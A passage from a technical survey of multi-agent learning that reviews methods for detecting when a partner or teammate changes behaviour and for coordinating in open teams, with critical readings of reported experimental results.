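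An ego agent that always cooperates won't notice if its opponent switches from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, so it will miss the chance to defect without being punished. DriftER therefore occasionally tries other actions, even after it has found a best response. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this drift exploration.

Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, tested an earlier version of DriftER in PowerTAC, a simulated electricity market in which brokers bid for energy. The opponent bid a price of 20 for the first 100 rounds and 34 after that. Before the switch, the ego agent could outbid it with 25, 30 or 35, but afterwards only 35 was enough. Over ten runs, DriftER took an average of 33 rounds to detect the switch. MDP-CL, an older method that learns a second model during play and compares it with the first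 every 25 rounds, took 85.

After detecting the switch, DriftER needed 25 more rounds to learn a new model, so it went about 58 rounds without a good one. It bought more energy than MDP-CL but was not clearly more profitable. In the full market simulation, DriftER's average profit was 253 and MDP-CL's was 261, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

### Finding switches in an image of likelihoods

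After a switch, an ego agent with a type library only has to identify which known type has replaced the old one, rather than learn a new model. Ravula and colleagues trained a neural network to do this in the pursuit task.

Their method, ConvCPD, arranges the evidence in a table with one row for each type and one column for each recent step. Each cell contains the probability that the type gave to the action the partner took at that step. If cells with higher probabilities are drawn brighter, the row for the partner's current type is usually the brightest. When the partner switches type, the bright line jumps to another row. Finding this jump is like recognising a pattern in a picture, so Ravula and colleagues used a convolutional network, a standard kind of network for images. It slides small filters across the table to find patterns across neighbouring steps and types.

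The network has one output for each possible switch from one type to another, and one for no switch. Its input at each step is a window of the most recent steps. If the most probable output is a switch, the ego agent assumes that the switch happened in the middle of the window, discards all the evidence from before that point, and applies Bayes' rule only to what came after. Detection is delayed by half a window because the network needs steps from both before and after the switch.

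Ravula and colleagues tested four window lengths. They measured how often the network identified the change correctly and how far off its estimate of the time was. They also measured how long the pair took to capture a prey in a game with six prey, and therefore six types, averaged over 150 trials:

| Window | Built-in delay | Accuracy | Typical timing error | Time to finish with a switching partner |
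|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 10 steps | 88% | 1.1 steps | Shortest of all the detectors |
| 16 steps | 8 steps | 72% | 1.5 steps | Longer than with 20 steps |
| 14 steps | 7 steps | 53% | 1.9 steps | Longer than when ignoring switches |
| 10 steps | 5 steps | 22% | 2.0 steps | Longer than when ignoring switches |

With the shorter windows, the ego agent would have done better with an ordinary belief that assumes a fixed type. Each false detection makes it discard good evidence and possibly walk to the wrong prey, and the shorter detection delay did not make up for this.

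The pair took longest with a Bayesian change-point detector from a 2007 paper by Fearnhead and Liu, which is related to the method of Adams and MacKay. Ravula and colleagues attribute this to the detector's assumption that behaviour between two switches comes from a single unchanging random process. Not all Bayesian methods make this assumption. The simple hazard-rate belief uses the probability that each type gives to an action in the current situation, so it can handle a partner that walks around corners.

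Ravula and colleagues did not test a hazard-rate belief, which might have been a stronger competitor. When two prey lie in different directions, each step towards the new prey raises its log odds relative to the old one by about 0.85. With six types and a hazard rate of 1%, the ego agent would need about seven steps to consider the two equally likely, whereas the best version of ConvCPD has a built-in delay of ten steps. Any detector would need longer if both prey were in the same direction.

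When the partner never switched, the pair took about as long with ConvCPD's 20-step window as with no detector. It took longer with windows of 14 or 10 steps, and with the Bayesian detector. These results show no improvement, although Ravula and colleagues conclude that ConvCPD improves performance even without change points.

ConvCPD also depends on a complete list of types. With six types the network has 31 outputs, and with 20 it would have 381. Adding a type requires retraining the network, and it has no output for a switch to an unlisted type. The training examples contained at most one switch per window, so the network did not learn to handle a partner that switches type twice within 20 steps.

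### Newer detectors

No single method has replaced ConvCPD. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, also start from a list of known types but need neither a window nor a trained detector. Their method, OPS-DeMo, keeps a running error E for each type. After each observed action a, it updates the error as follows:

E ← E + (1 − π(a)) − d

Here π(a) is the probability of the action under the type. The correction d is needed because even the true type sometimes takes improbable actions. It is a weighted average of the error expected if the agent follows the type and the error expected if it acts completely at random. A strictness setting between 0 and 1 determines the weight of the first error. E can't fall below zero or rise above a threshold. When E for the currently assumed type reaches the threshold, the ego agent switches to the type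 with the lowest E.

This is similar to CUSUM, but it uses probabilities instead of their logarithms. For the 0.8 type, the two expected errors are 0.32 and 0.5, so a strictness of 0.9 makes d equal to 0.338. On average, E falls by only 0.018 per move while the agent still follows that type, and rises by 0.342 per move if the agent switches to the 0.2 type. A higher strictness makes the rise faster but the fall slower, so chance errors are more likely to add up to a false alarm. The method can't detect some switches. For example, if the agent switches from the 0.8 type to always going left, every move lowers E, because left was the most likely move under the old type.

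Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo in a game where two predators had to catch two moving prey at the same time, one each. The partner switched targets every 100 steps. With OPS-DeMo, the ego agent averaged a reward of 90.0 per episode, compared with 60.1 for a single policy trained with the same switching partner. That policy's input was only the current positions, with no record of the partner's earlier moves. The result therefore shows that inferring the partner's target helps, but not that OPS-DeMo detects switches better than ConvCPD or a hazard-rate belief. The partner had only two types, and the ego agent knew both.

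Learned detectors can be faster than general statistical ones. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds using robot arms. The best learned detectors caught more than 82% of switches within three steps, while Bayesian online change-point detection with a hazard rate of 1/100 caught 58%.

If the ego agent has no list of types and can't see what the others do, it can still monitor its own payoff. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested this with a pair of agents that were learning to communicate. Its detector smooths the team's payoffs, measures how much the smoothed values fluctuate, and tests whether recent fluctuations differ from earlier ones. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers changed which landmark earned the reward. The detector took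 an average of 251 episodes to detect the change and raised about 11 false alarms before it. Without the step that measures fluctuations, detection took only 104 episodes, but there were 298 false alarms before the change. Applied directly to the raw payoffs, the test raised no false alarms but detected the change in only one of three runs, after more than 18,000 episodes.

These delays don't apply directly to a teammate that switches type, because it was the task that changed and both agents were still learning. But they show that a change can be hard to detect from a noisy payoff. If a change in behaviour doesn't affect the payoff, the ego agent can't detect it this way, though it also has less reason to react.

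An agent can also restart learning from time to time without identifying the opponent's type. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games in which the ego agent never sees its opponent's actions, and gives an algorithm that adapts its restarts to how much the opponent changes. Over K episodes with L switches, the algorithm's total loss compared with the paper's benchmark grows no faster than about √(L·K), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 episodes, that averages 0.1 per episode with 100 switches and 0.01 with one. The algorithm does not need to know the number of switches in advance.

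A detector is useful only if the ego agent recovers after the alarm. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) measures recovery as the number of hands until a poker agent's recent results are again consistently better than those of a reference strategy. In the hardest test, where the opponent established a pattern and then abandoned it, the paper's agent recovered after 11.9 hands on average, compared with 22.5 for a search-based method and 41.7 for one that relies on counts of past actions. Twelve hands are far too few to learn a new opponent from scratch, so the agent must have recovered mainly by using prior knowledge or by no longer exploiting the old pattern. Its detector was least accurate when the opponent changed gradually over 20 to 40 hands. Given one random moment with a shift and one without, it would score the moment with the shift higher 86% of the time for gradual changes and 90% for the abandoned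 pattern.

Language models that summarise a partner's character can also be slow to update their beliefs when the partner changes. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), agents kept profiles of how cooperative and how competent their partner was. One test used two 50-round games in which a scripted partner reversed one of these traits halfway through. In one game, agents with profiles then judged the partner's competence less accurately than agents without them, and its cooperativeness about equally well. In the other, the profiles still helped in several cases. The paper attributes the lag to the method's emphasis on dominant patterns in the whole history, and the agents had no mechanism for detecting a change.

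## Systems trained to follow behaviour that changes mid-task

A designer who uses a separate detector has to choose its threshold or window, decide how much evidence to discard after an alarm, and supply a response for each type. Alternatively, one network can learn all of this from training episodes in which partners sometimes change type halfway through. It receives no alarm, but learns how quickly to revise its belief because revising too late or too readily lowers its score.

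### What training with switches teaches

Like DPT, a network that learns to predict well approximates a Bayesian belief over its training partners. If those partners switch type, how often they switch acts as a hazard rate, and the network learns to discount old evidence at a matching speed. The most accurate network for partners that never switch keeps all its old evidence, so it is slow to detect a change.

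The network also learns any regularity in the timing of switches. Suppose every training episode contains exactly one switch, at a random step from 30 to 100. A network that can count steps may learn that no partner switches at step 10, that a partner that has not switched before step 91 has a one in ten chance of switching at that step, and that no partner switches twice. None of this would help it with a partner that follows a different schedule.

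Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Single Stationary Policies* that one policy network is not enough for human partners, whose behaviour keeps changing. Some systems designed for mid-task changes train only with partners that keep one type throughout each episode, and rely on another mechanism to follow a switch.

### Fastap

*Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents Fastap, a system for teams in which some members may be replaced at any step. Fastap first generates many groups of teammates and sorts them into clusters, treating groups that behave alike as one type. It uses a Chinese restaurant process, which does not need a preset number of clusters. When group k arrives, its prior probability of joining a cluster that already has n groups is n/(k − 1 + α), and its probability of starting a new cluster is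 α/(k − 1 + α).

One of the games used an α of 0.5. With that value, if the first seven groups form clusters of four, two and one, the eighth has prior probabilities of 0.53, 0.27 and 0.13 of joining them, and 0.07 of starting its own. Fastap multiplies each prior by the probability a decoder gives the group's actions under that assignment, then picks the assignment with the largest product.

Next, an encoder learns to turn the history of an episode into a vector z that represents the current teammates. Part of its training loss is:

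Σ E[ |z_t − z̄_m|² ] − log det R

Here z̄_m is a running average of the vectors for cluster m, and the sum runs over clusters. The first term penalises every step at which the vector differs from its cluster's average, including the earliest steps, so the encoder has to settle quickly. The second term keeps the clusters apart. R is a matrix whose entry for clusters i and j is exp(−κ · |z̄_i − z̄_j|²), where κ is a constant. For two clusters at distance d, the determinant of R is 1 − exp(−2κd²). As the clusters merge, the determinant falls to zero and the penalty grows without limit.

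This encoder takes the whole game as input, which is possible only in training. As in ODITS, each controlled agent has a second encoder that learns to produce similar information from the agent's own observations.

The paper is inconsistent about whether training included switches. Zhang and colleagues' training algorithm keeps the same teammates for a whole episode, and they write that sudden changes happen only in evaluation. But in the results section, they describe training with switches every five to eight steps. If training had no switches, this loss did not train the encoder to change a cluster assignment once it had made one.

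The most detailed results come from a foraging game on a 6 by 6 grid. Two controlled agents work with one or two others, and they often have to stand next to the same food together to collect it. Episodes last at most 25 steps, so with a change every five to eight steps, the teammates change about three times. The convolutional detector of Ravula and colleagues, with its built-in delay of ten steps, would usually be a switch behind. The average returns, out of a possible 1, were:

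| Method | Same teammates throughout | Change every 5 to 8 steps | Change every 6 or 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastap | 0.642 | 0.562 | 0.567 |
| ODITS | 0.637 | 0.352 | 0.487 |
| ESCP | 0.618 | 0.404 | 0.556 |
| LIAM | 0.597 | 0.415 | 0.454 |
| Fastap without clustering | 0.594 | 0.400 | 0.444 |
| QMIX, with no model of teammates | 0.569 | 0.306 | 0.444 |

Fastap takes its loss function from ESCP, a method for single agents in changing environments. With changes every five to eight steps, Fastap's return fell by 12% and ODITS's by 45%.

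The size of Fastap's lead is uncertain, though. Changes come 6.5 steps apart on average in both of the last two columns, so the two tests should be about equally hard, but ESCP scored 0.404 in one and 0.556, almost level with Fastap, in the other. When the time between changes ranged from two to nine steps, ESCP was slightly ahead, 0.514 to 0.484, but both scores varied by about 0.3 between runs. Fastap also did best in three other games, including a StarCraft battle, both with and without changes.

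Zhang and colleagues removed Fastap's components one at a time in two of the games. Clustering mattered most in foraging. Predicting the teammates' observations and actions, as LIAM does, brought only a slight improvement.

### TALENTS

TALENTS, the system in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, also trains with one type of partner per episode. It follows changes using a forgetting rule that the designers add after training.

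The system starts with 500 to 700 recorded games of Overcooked between trained agents. A variational autoencoder encodes 50 steps of one player's behaviour and learns to predict the next 50 actions. A standard algorithm then groups the latent values into clusters, 11 in one kitchen. During training, the decoder plays the partner, acting as a member of one cluster for a whole game. The ego agent has a single policy network, plus a learned adjustment for each cluster that makes some actions more likely and others less.

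In play, each cluster's decoder predicts the partner's next action, and TALENTS keeps a weight w for each cluster. After every action it performs two updates:

w̃ = w · p^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to one

w = (1 − α) · w̃ + α/K

Here p is the probability of the observed action under the cluster, and K is the number of clusters. The ego agent then uses the adjustment for the cluster with the highest weight. Herbster and Warmuth introduced this algorithm, called fixed share, in 1998. If η is 1, it is equivalent to a Bayesian belief with a hazard rate.

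TALENTS uses an η of 0.2 and an α of 0.4, so it learns little from each action and forgets very fast. With only the 0.8 and 0.2 types, the weight of the 0.8 type would stay below 60% however many times the partner went left. Two consecutive moves right would put the 0.2 type ahead, and the 0.8 type makes two such moves about once every 30 steps. The ego agent therefore follows a real switch almost at once, but often reacts to switches that haven't happened.

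If the designer chooses α well, fixed share guarantees a total prediction loss not much higher than that of the best sequence of types chosen in hindsight. The paper concludes that with a completely new kind of partner, TALENTS will do no worse than the best response to the closest training type. But the guarantee covers only predictions, and a type that predicts well can still lead to a response with a poor payoff. The guarantee also assumes the best α, which for one switch in a game of 2,400 steps is about 0.0004, a thousandth of the value TALENTS uses.

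*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same system, tested it with a partner that was replaced halfway through the game. In a comparison version that never forgets, the belief remained fixed on the first partner and the reward dropped in the second half, as one would expect after 1,200 steps of evidence for that partner. The test shows that some forgetting is necessary, but not that fixed share works better than a detector or a lower α.

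The number of clusters also affected the score. In one kitchen, TALENTS scored 866 with 11 clusters and 651 when there was only one cluster and so nothing to infer. But more clusters did not always help, as TALENTS scored 620 with four and 649 with 16.

With unfamiliar trained partners, TALENTS averaged 606 across the kitchens, compared with 549 for E3T, which also predicts its partner's actions, and 313 for PACE. PACE was at a disadvantage in a single game because it normally learns about a partner over several episodes. In the one kitchen with a strict division of labour, TALENTS did worse than an agent trained directly with the original population. The researchers suspect that many of the partners TALENTS generated there were too incompetent for the ego agent to learn much.

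### TALENTS with human partners

The researchers also recruited 119 people online to play the same version of Overcooked, which has order timers and bonuses for fast delivery. Each person was assigned to one of three kitchens and played three four-minute games, one with each of three agents in random order. The agents were TALENTS, GAMMA and the agent trained directly with the population. GAMMA also trains with generated partners but does not sort them into types. None of the agents had trained on human data, and the researchers slowed all three down to human speed.

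Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. Participants also rated TALENTS as more fluent to work with and more trustworthy than the population-trained agent, but the paper reports no significant advantage over GAMMA in these ratings. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings.

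This is good evidence that TALENTS works well with people, but we can learn little from it about how well TALENTS follows switches. Nobody asked the participants to change strategy, and the paper does not report how often they did. The study did not include the version that never forgets, so the higher scores may come from better training partners or from recognising each person's usual style.

Following a partner is not always best if the partner's strategy is poor. *From Following to Leading* (Li, 2026), a thesis, also studies agents that model how a partner learns and use that model to steer the partner towards better joint habits.

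### Robot arms trained on labelled switches

Naik and colleagues trained their detectors on episodes in which a robot arm's behaviour changes mid-task. In their simulation, two arms share a workspace of 60 by 40 centimetres. The ego arm picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. The other arm follows one of four scripts: a helper moves the object towards the ego arm, a competitor races to grasp it, a blocker gets in the way, and a passive arm hardly moves. This second arm changes script once per 200-step episode, at a random step from 30 to 100. The four scripts allow 12 possible changes. The researchers ran 240 test episodes for each of five random seeds.

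Their own system, UA-ToM, adds a network of about a million parameters to a robot-control model whose weights stay frozen. The network maintains a running belief, draws on recent observations, and compares its belief with a stored average for each type. It also measures how far the other arm's last action differed from the one the network predicted. The training data include labels for the current type and the moment of the switch, and the network learns to predict both, along with the other arm's actions. The other learned detectors were trained on the same data with the same goals.

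Naik and colleagues compared ten methods, including one that ignores switches and two that receive information a real robot would not have. They counted a collision whenever the ends of the two arms came within 10 centimetres of each other, whether or not they touched. They also ran a longer test, with 300-step episodes and ten seeds, in which they counted the steps after the switch that the arms spent within 15 centimetres of each other:

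| Method | Switches detected within 3 steps | Collisions after the switch, main test | Collisions after the switch, longer test | Steps at close range, longer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | – | 2.34 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Told when the switch happens | – | 1.07 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Told the current type | 86% | 1.10 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| UA-ToM | 86% | 1.01 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Mamba (sequence model) | 85% | 1.11 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
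| Transformer | 83% | 1.29 | – | – |
| LIAM | 62% | 0.99 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Bayesian online change-point detection | 58% | 1.06 | – | – |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 33% | 1.15 | – | – |
| Bayesian theory of mind | 30% | 1.20 | – | – |

Detection rates within three steps (150 milliseconds) ranged from 30% to 86%. UA-ToM was less than a percentage point ahead of Mamba, a general-purpose sequence model with about a quarter as many parameters. UA-ToM's rate varied between 83% and 89% across seeds, so the two were practically equal.

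Some of the reported delays contradict one another. Naik and colleagues write that every method detected 100% of switches within five steps, but they also report a 75th-percentile delay of six steps for the GRU, so about a quarter of its detections took six steps or more. The average delays, between 9.9 and 12.5 steps for the practical detectors, also contradict the 100% claim, because an average can't exceed five if no delay does. Unless Naik and colleagues measured these delays in some different way, that claim can't be right, though the ranking within three steps may still be.

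The detection rates also leave out false alarms. In a separate test with one seed, UA-ToM scored 0.56 on F1, which falls with both missed switches and false alarms. If it caught 86% of switches there too, nearly six in ten of its alarms were false. Without the prediction errors, its F1 score fell to 0.12, so it detected switches between robot arms mostly from the other arm's unexpected actions.

In the main test, detection cut collisions after the switch from 2.34 to an average of 1.11. The benefit did not recur in the longer test, where the robot with no detection had 2.4 collisions. UA-ToM had 2.6, as did a robot with perfect detection, which was told exactly when the switch happened. Mamba and LIAM each had about one more collision than the robot with no detection. Naik and colleagues emphasise that UA-ToM spent less time at close range than the robot with perfect detection, which they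 attribute to UA-ToM's smoother change of belief. But the robot with no detection spent about as little time at close range as UA-ToM, and the differences among these three are smaller than the reported uncertainty.

UA-ToM's collisions more than doubled from the main test to the longer one, while those of the robot with no detection hardly changed, and the paper doesn't explain why. Until someone does, the halving of collisions in the main test is weak evidence that detecting switches makes robots safer. In both tests, the other arm followed the same four scripts as in training.

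### Noticing, naming and performing

To follow a switch, an ego agent has to notice the change, work out the new type, and then play well with it. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others, so each needs its own measure.

To notice that a partner has changed, the ego agent only needs to see that the old type predicts the partner's moves badly. Identifying the new type can take longer. Suppose a partner that always goes left switches either to "always right" or to "right, then up". Its first move to the right reveals the switch, but the ego agent needs the second move to identify the new type. Detection rates, delays and false alarms measure how well the agent notices changes. The share of steps at which it infers the right type measures identification. Its payoff after the switch, compared with that of an agent that knew the new type all along, measures performance.

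Naik and colleagues measured both how well UA-ToM noticed changes and how well it performed. UA-ToM also outputs a type, but they don't report how often the type was right. The main results for Fastap and TALENTS are returns, with a few plots of how their internal estimates change after a switch. Ma and colleagues' sudden-change test of PACE reported a success rate but not how often PACE noticed the new partner. A low return in such a test could mean that the agent missed the switch, chose the wrong type, or had no good response to the right one.

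In the robot tests, detecting more switches did not always mean safer movement. LIAM detected 97% of switches in the longer test, about as many as UA-ToM, but spent nearly three times as long as UA-ToM at close range. In the main test, the Transformer detected 83% of switches within three steps and had the most collisions of any detector, while LIAM detected 62% and had the fewest. The differences in collisions were small, but they give no sign that faster detection led to safer movement.

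### When the change is known

An ego agent may know exactly how another agent has changed and still lack a good response. Fastap and TALENTS learn their responses in advance, which works only when the other agent behaves like their training partners. In *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026) instead calculate how the ego agent's current policy should change.

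They describe the other agent's behaviour by a number κ and the ego agent's policy by its parameters θ. For each κ, some θ is best, at least among similar policies. At that point, the gradient of the expected payoff J with respect to θ is zero, because no small change to the policy would help. When κ changes, the gradient is usually no longer zero, so the old policy is no longer the best one. The policy sensitivity S is the rate at which the best θ moves as κ changes:

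S = −H⁻¹M

new θ ≈ old θ + S · (change in κ)

H describes how the gradient changes with the ego agent's own policy, and M describes how it changes with the other agent's behaviour. The correction is first-order, so it assumes the best policy moves in a straight line.

For example, suppose θ is the distance a car keeps from another car, κ is how erratically the other car drives, and the payoff is κ²θ − θ²/2. The gradient is κ² − θ, so the best distance is κ². At κ = 1, the best distance is 1, H is −1 and M is 2, so S is 2. If κ rises to 1.1, the correction gives a distance of 1.2, close to the true best of 1.21. If κ rises to 2, the correction gives 3, but the best distance is 4.

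For a neural network, H and M are large tables that must include effects passing through all the later moves of both agents. Shi and colleagues follow these effects for a chosen number of steps and treat the value of everything after that as fixed. On a small grid where they could calculate the exact answer, the error generally shrank as they followed more steps.

They tested the correction in a larger game on a 20 by 20 grid. The ego agent controls two attackers, one of which secretly holds a key and has to reach the far side. A defender watches how they move and updates its belief about which one has the key. κ sets how much the defender relies on that belief. A feint by the attacker without the key helps against a defender that acts on its belief, but does little against one that ignores it. An ego agent that learns κ has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore knows that its policy is out of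 date, but not how much more it should feint.

Across six changes in κ of 0.2 to 0.6, the corrected policy earned 0.21 to 0.66 more than the old one before any retraining, even though the calculation looked only one step ahead. With further training, this advantage lasted in several cases and narrowed in others.

The method needs more information than a detector provides. The ego agent must know the old and new values of κ, have a model of how the other agent's behaviour affects the game, and start from a policy that was already the best of its kind. It can then apply the correction mid-task. The retraining in this experiment took 300,000 steps, or at least 5,000 episodes, so it could help only in later games.

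## Teams whose members come and go

When a partner switches type, the team stays the same size. In an open team, members may also join or leave during the task, so the ego agent has to track how many teammates it has, what type each one is and how they affect one another.

### How composition adds to the data problem

Suppose there are five types and three teammates that the ego agent can tell apart. Each teammate can have any of the five types, which gives 5³, or 125, possible assignments. If only the mix of types matters, not which teammate has which, there are 35 mixes. If the number of teammates can range from one to four, there are 780 assignments and 125 mixes.

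These numbers matter less for identifying the team than for responding to it. An ego agent that sees everyone's actions can keep a separate belief about each teammate and update it at every step. If the types are as distinct as the 0.8 and 0.2 types, the agent needs about seven steps to be 99% sure of one teammate's type, and eight or nine to be 99% sure of all three. But a system that stores a separate response for every combination of teammates, as PLASTIC-Policy does, would need 125 responses for one to four teammates, and enough training games to learn each one.

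The ego agent also has to identify each newcomer from scratch. If this takes seven steps and the newcomer stays for 30, it takes up nearly a quarter of the stay. If the types are as similar as the 0.55 and 0.45 types, the newcomer will leave long before the ego agent can identify it.

Payoffs are harder to interpret as well. In the game Wolfpack, hunters chase prey on a grid, and a capture takes at least two hunters next to the same prey. Each hunter in the pack then gets 2 points for every pack member, while a hunter that stands next to a prey alone loses half a point. If the ego agent and one teammate step up to a prey at the same time, the ego agent gets 4 points. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent credits all 4 points to its own step, so it will overvalue that step when its next teammate wanders about.

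### Graph-based Policy Learning

Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, presented the first algorithm designed for ad hoc teamwork in open teams. At each step, Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) does four things:

1. It updates a type vector for every agent, using a recurrent network that reads the agent's position and the state of the game. A newcomer's vector starts as all zeros, and GPL deletes the vector of an agent that leaves.
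2. It predicts each teammate's next action with a graph network. This network treats every agent as a node and passes information between the nodes, so each prediction can depend on who else is present. It applies the same calculations to every node and every pair, so it accepts a team of any size.
3. It estimates the value of every combination of actions as a sum of terms for single agents and terms for pairs.
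4. It averages those values over the predicted actions of the teammates and picks its own best action.

The sum in the third step is:

Q(a) = Σ Q_j(a_j) + Σ Q_jk(a_j, a_k)

The first sum runs over all agents, including the ego agent, and the second over all pairs. Q_j is what agent j's action contributes to the ego agent's payoff, now and later, and Q_jk is the extra effect on that payoff of agents j and k's actions together. Both also depend on the type vectors. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 combinations of actions, but GPL needs only 25 individual values and 250 pairwise ones.

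Averaging over the teammates' actions gives the value of the ego agent's own action x:

E(x) = Q_i(x) + Σ_j Σ_a p_j(a) · Q_ij(x, a) + terms that do not depend on x

Here i is the ego agent and p_j(a) is the predicted probability that teammate j takes action a. Suppose the ego agent and one teammate are each one step from a prey, and ignore later rewards. Stepping up to the prey has an individual value of −0.5, and the pair term adds 4.5 if the teammate steps up too. If the teammate does so with probability 0.8, the step is worth −0.5 + 0.8 × 4.5, or 3.1 points. If the probability is 0.05, the step is worth about −0.3, and the ego agent should wait.

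The terms that do not depend on x do not affect the ego agent's choice, but they matter in training because they can account for payoffs that the teammates produced among themselves. Without these terms, training would credit those payoffs to the ego agent's action.

Individual and pairwise terms can't represent every reward function exactly. With three hunters around a prey, each gets 6 points, but the terms in the example would add up to −0.5 + 4.5 + 4.5, or 8.5. No other choice of terms gets every case right either, though the best choice is never off by more than about 0.3 points. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that using only these terms could lower returns in games with certain reward functions.

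GPL needs no type labels, because it learns from the errors in its predictions of its teammates' actions and its own payoffs. Since every agent shares the same value networks, the ego agent can also learn from what its teammates do. In FortAttack, a team of defenders shoots at attackers who are trying to reach a fort. When any defender hits an attacker, GPL can learn that shooting an attacker within range is valuable, which raises the value of the ego agent's own shots. An agent without these pairwise terms has to score a hit itself first, which is hard for a beginner facing trained attackers. During training, the value GPL assigned to such shots correlated with its return at 0.85.

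### Familiar types in larger teams

Rahman and colleagues trained GPL in teams of up to three agents and tested it in teams of up to five. In Wolfpack, a teammate stayed for 25 to 35 steps, then waited at least 15 to 25 steps before it could return. In a foraging game, it stayed for 15 to 25 steps and waited at least 10 to 20. An ego agent with two teammates therefore lost one about every 15 steps in Wolfpack and every 10 in foraging, and about twice as often with four teammates. In FortAttack, agents left when an opponent shot them and could come back after at most 80 steps. Each returning teammate got a new type at random, so observations from before it left did not help predict what it would do.

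The types themselves came from the same list in training and testing, with nine in Wolfpack and nine in foraging. Only the larger teams and the mixtures they allow were new. These were the average test returns over eight training runs:

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | 2.32 | 36.4 | 14.2 |
| Graph network, with predicted actions as extra input | 1.80 | 30.9 | 8.1 |
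| Graph network, no predictions | 2.07 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Fixed-size network, with predicted actions as extra input | 1.22 | 14.2 | −3.5 |
| Fixed-size network, no predictions | 1.41 | 20.6 | −3.5 |

A second version of GPL, with a different learning rule, scored slightly higher in all three games. In foraging, GPL's lead over the plain graph network was small, and only the second version's lead was statistically significant.

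Rahman and colleagues conclude that graph networks are important for handling new team sizes. The foraging and FortAttack results support this, but in Wolfpack the plain graph network did much worse than the fixed-size network. Predicting the teammates' actions was not enough either. Two other methods used the same kind of action predictor as GPL but passed its output to the value network as extra input, which lowered returns in foraging. GPL instead uses the predictions as weights in a formula that holds for any number of teammates, so it doesn't have to learn from small teams how to use them in large ones.

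In their later paper, Rahman and colleagues extended GPL to an ego agent that sees only part of the game and so must also estimate which teammates are present out of sight. One version kept a collection of complete guesses about which teammates were present, their types and their latest actions. Others used autoencoders to compress the ego agent's history into a vector. The first version tracked which hidden teammates existed better, but the autoencoder versions achieved higher returns because they represented the state and the teammates' actions more accurately. The autoencoder versions also performed better with new team sizes and with teammates that had not appeared in training.

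That last result is experimental and does not yet have a theoretical explanation. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), which builds on GPL, assumes that graph networks generalise across agent types.

### Several controlled agents among strangers

GPL controls one agent, but a company might send several robots to work alongside another company's. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which one algorithm controls some of the members and the rest are strangers. Copying a good single agent may not work in such a team. For example, suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. The strangers choose 1 a third of the time.

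With two strangers and one controlled agent, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever the controlled agent does, so training could produce any policy. If the agent has learned always to choose 1, a team of two copies and one stranger will lose every game. With two copies that randomise independently using the same policy, the team wins at most 4/9 of the time. If one controlled agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

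The paper's system, POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling), trains the controlled agents together. Each agent has an encoder, trained as in LIAM, that describes the whole team with a single vector. A policy network uses the vector to choose actions, and a value network uses it to estimate future payoff. The value network also learns from the strangers' experience, and this markedly improved returns in the two tasks where Wang and colleagues tested it.

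POAM's controlled agents all run the same policy network, so they can take different roles only if their inputs differ. It is therefore unclear whether POAM can solve the game that motivates it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may do badly when agents need very different roles.

They tested POAM in a predator-prey game and four StarCraft battles. The mix of controlled agents and strangers changed only at the start of each episode. The strangers came from teams trained with five standard algorithms. POAM reached higher final returns than all the alternatives in three of the five tasks. In the two largest battles, with eight and ten agents on the controlled side, a version without the encoder eventually did about as well. A version trained with only one controlled agent and then copied did well only in some tasks. Each result comes from three training runs.

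A further test used teammates trained with the same five algorithms but in new training runs. These teammates were still unfamiliar to POAM because separately trained teams had developed incompatible habits. POAM did significantly better than the version without the encoder in three tasks and slightly better in the other two. Its predictions of its teammates also became more accurate as an episode went on, which is direct evidence that it was learning about the current team.

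### Members that also change their behaviour

GPL assumes that a teammate keeps the same type from when it enters until it leaves. It starts a new type vector when one teammate replaces another. But if a teammate switches type without leaving, its vector still reflects the old behaviour, and GPL hasn't learned to discard that information because its training never included such a switch. Rahman and colleagues write that teammates like this might need more complex models.

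*Collaboration with Dynamic Open Ad Hoc Team via Team State Modelling* (Sun, Zhang and Cao, 2025) introduces Open-OTAF, a method for teams in which both kinds of change occur. It sorts teammate policies into clusters with a Chinese restaurant process, as Fastap does, and infers the current teamwork situation from a limited view, as ODITS does. It represents the team as a graph with different kinds of relationship between agents, so it can handle any number of teammates. Sun and colleagues report that it earned more reward and learned faster than earlier methods in foraging, Wolfpack, FortAttack and a navigation game.

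The return in such games can fall when new members arrive or when existing ones switch type. To show how well a system handles each, researchers would need one test in which members are replaced but never switch type and another in which they switch type but never leave.

### When the average for a type is misleading

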